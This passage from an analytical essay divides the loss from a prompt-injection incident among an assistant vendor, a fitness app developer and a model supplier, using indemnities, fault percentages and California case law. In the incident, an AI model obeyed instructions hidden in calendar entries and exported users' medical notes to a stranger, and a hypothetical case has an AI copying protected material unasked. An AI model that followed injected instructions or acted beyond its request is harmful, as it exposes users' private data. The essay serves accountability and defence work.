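Naming one party for each check doesn't settle how to divide the loss when several checks fail. In the fitness app example, either the vendor's confirmation step or a restriction on the export address would have stopped the leak. CoSAI's framework explicitly leaves liability to laws and contracts, so a court could use it to identify whose control failed but not to decide how much that company owes. The cloud comparison is also imperfect, because a business can configure its own servers but the fitness app's developer can't configure the vendor's assistant. The comparison works better when developers run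 a model from their own code. For functions that an app exposes to an assistant, the framework's supporters can fairly reply that a clear list of failed checks is still a better starting point than a general argument about blame.

Mukherjee and Chang try to add the missing weights by drawing a case as a graph, in which arrows show how people and companies influenced an AI system. An arrow is heavier if the person or company pushed the system towards a harmful goal, could have foreseen the harm or neglected a reasonable safeguard. In their hypothetical case, a user innocently asks for a market report and the AI launches other programs that copy protected material. The AI's developer gets a heavy weight, partly because the system didn't ask for approval of each action. The user gets a light weight, but would get a heavy one for telling the AI to bypass access restrictions.

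In the example case, the method might give the vendor a heavy weight, the developer a moderate one and the model supplier a light one. Counting these as 3, 2 and 1 would produce shares of 50%, 33% and 17%, while counting them as 5, 3 and 1 would produce 56%, 33% and 11%. Mukherjee and Chang allow numerical scales but don't say which to use, and their method doesn't cover damages or whether an action caused the harm. It helps organise the evidence, but any percentages it produces still depend on judgement.

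### Making whoever profits pay

It can also seem fair for a company that earns money from an activity to bear the losses it regularly causes. The law partly reflects this idea when it makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work. A large company can spread the cost over more users. A vendor with 100 million users could cover the €151,300 with about 0.15 cents from each, while a developer with 20,000 users would need more than €7.50 from each.

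This principle is hard to apply between the companies. If the assistant is free, nobody can say what the vendor earned from a weekly summary. A supplier that collects a large licence fee could owe more than the vendor, although it didn't control confirmations. A careless developer whose app loses money might owe nothing. Supporters can reply that profit is still a good reason to let users collect from the vendor first, even if it doesn't set exact shares. That is convincing, but it doesn't help the vendor and the developer settle their dispute afterwards.

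The €400 from Harm C is an exception. The developer received this money for a plan the user never wanted and should return it regardless of fault. If the vendor took a commission on the sale, it should return that too.

### Letting the contract decide

If the developer's indemnity covers the whole loss, the developer pays €151,300. Companies have good reasons to settle the matter by contract, because they then know in advance who bears the risk, can buy insurance, and avoid an expensive dispute about percentages. If they negotiated as equals, they would probably give each risk to the company best able to manage it and adjust the price to match.

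The fitness app's developer couldn't negotiate, and it could neither see nor change the export's risk rating. A full indemnity also gives the vendor less reason to fix the rating, because someone else pays if it doesn't. In Zhang and Xu's economic model, an agent's provider likewise underinvests in safety if part of the harm falls on others. The vendor can reply that it still faces regulators, bad publicity and developers who can't afford to honour the indemnity. Those pressures are real, but the vendor in the example case still hadn't fixed the rating after five months.

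The argument for following the contract is much stronger between the vendor and the model supplier. Two large companies can negotiate, test the model and agree on who bears the loss if it obeys injected instructions. If they have done so, a court has little reason to replace their agreement with its own percentage split of the loss.

The amount the developer pays depends heavily on which principle is used. Suppose a court looked only at failed checks, and blamed the vendor for the missing export prompt and a vague purchase prompt, and the developer for the missing undo. The developer would then pay €900, compared with €151,300 under the contract.

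### The example case in euros

Neither result fits the evidence very well, since both companies could have prevented the leak. A reasonable split, for illustration, is 50% for the vendor, 35% for the developer and 15% for the model supplier. The vendor pays the most because it controlled the confirmation and had received a warning. The developer pays a share because its export function accepted any address. The supplier's 15% assumes that its model was easier to fool than comparable models. If it wasn't, the supplier should probably pay nothing.

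| Situation | Platform vendor | App developer | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indemnity holds in full | €0 | €151,300 | €0 |
| A court divides the loss 50:35:15 | €75,650 | €52,955 | €22,695 |
| The same division, but the supplier is not liable | €89,000 | €62,300 | €0 |
| The same division, but the developer is insolvent | about €116,385 | €0 | about €34,915 |

The indemnity protects the vendor but not necessarily the supplier. After paying the full €151,300, the developer could still try to recover €22,695 from the supplier, although the two have no contract.

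Suppose the loss is divided 50:35:15 between the vendor, the developer and the supplier, and the developer has already paid €30,000 for the notices while the vendor has paid the users the other €121,300. The vendor has paid €45,650 more than its share. It can recover €22,955 from the developer, which gets credit for the notices, and €22,695 from the supplier. Either claim could easily cost more in legal fees than it brings in, so a settlement is likely.

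The calculation for an insolvent developer follows the California Court of Appeal's *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983). A jury had awarded $1.5 million and put 10% of the fault on a hospital, 40% on one doctor and 50% on another, who then filed for bankruptcy. The remaining doctor wanted to split the missing share equally with the hospital. The court instead divided it according to their fault, so the hospital bore 20% of the whole award and the doctor 80%. It also ordered that any money later recovered from the bankrupt doctor go to the other two in the same ratio. Under this method, the vendor and the supplier in the example case would divide the loss 50:15. An equal split of the developer's share would raise the supplier's bill to about €49,170, more than twice its original share.

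California's rule on non-economic damages could move some of this loss back to the users. If a court treated the €100 payments as compensation for distress, the vendor and the supplier wouldn't have to cover the insolvent developer's 35% of them. The users would lose €42,000 in total, or €35 each. They could lose more if the jury assigned the attacker a share of the fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury put 75% of the fault on a man who had attacked a bar's customer and 20% on the bar, and the bar owed only 20% of the customer's non-economic damages.

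Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents should have to carry insurance or post a bond. Requiring the same of developers whose apps have sensitive functions would reduce the risk of insolvency, but would make such apps more expensive for small companies to offer.

### What happens if one fact changes

If the vendor had received no report, its share should be lower, because it would have had less reason to review the rating. The share shouldn't fall to zero, since researchers had publicly demonstrated invitation attacks in 2025 and a low rating for exporting medical notes was a poor choice even without a report. If the vendor's share fell to 40% and the others rose in proportion, the vendor would pay €60,520, the developer €63,546 and the supplier €27,234. The lack of a report could affect the indemnity even more, because the vendor's knowledge of the danger is the developer's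 best argument against the indemnity in California. Without the report, the developer might have to pay the full €151,300.

Suppose instead that the developer had required confirmation before every export. If the vendor's software had skipped that step, the developer's share should fall almost to zero, and the vendor and supplier would pay roughly what they pay when the developer is insolvent. If the users had seen the prompt and approved it, the division would depend on what the prompt told them. A prompt that clearly showed the notes and the stranger's address would greatly reduce the developer's share. It would also help the vendor, because the lack of a prompt from the vendor itself would matter less. Some users might then bear part of their own loss.

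The loss would also have been smaller. If only 17% of the 1,200 users had refused the export, as testers did early in a session in Anthropic's experiment, 204 people's notes would have stayed private and compensation would have fallen by €20,400.

Finally, suppose the model supplier had told the vendor that its model often obeyed instructions hidden in calendar entries. The supplier's share should fall and the vendor's should rise, because the vendor knew about the weakness and still connected the model to calendars and medical records. With shares of 60%, 35% and 5%, the vendor would pay €90,780, the developer €52,955 and the supplier €7,565. Under CoSAI's approach, disclosure wouldn't excuse the supplier completely, because the supplier is responsible for the model's susceptibility as well as for documenting it. If the supplier had published the warning where app developers could read it,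 the developer's share might rise slightly too. If the supplier had known about the weakness and hidden it from the vendor, the supplier's share should be well above 15%.
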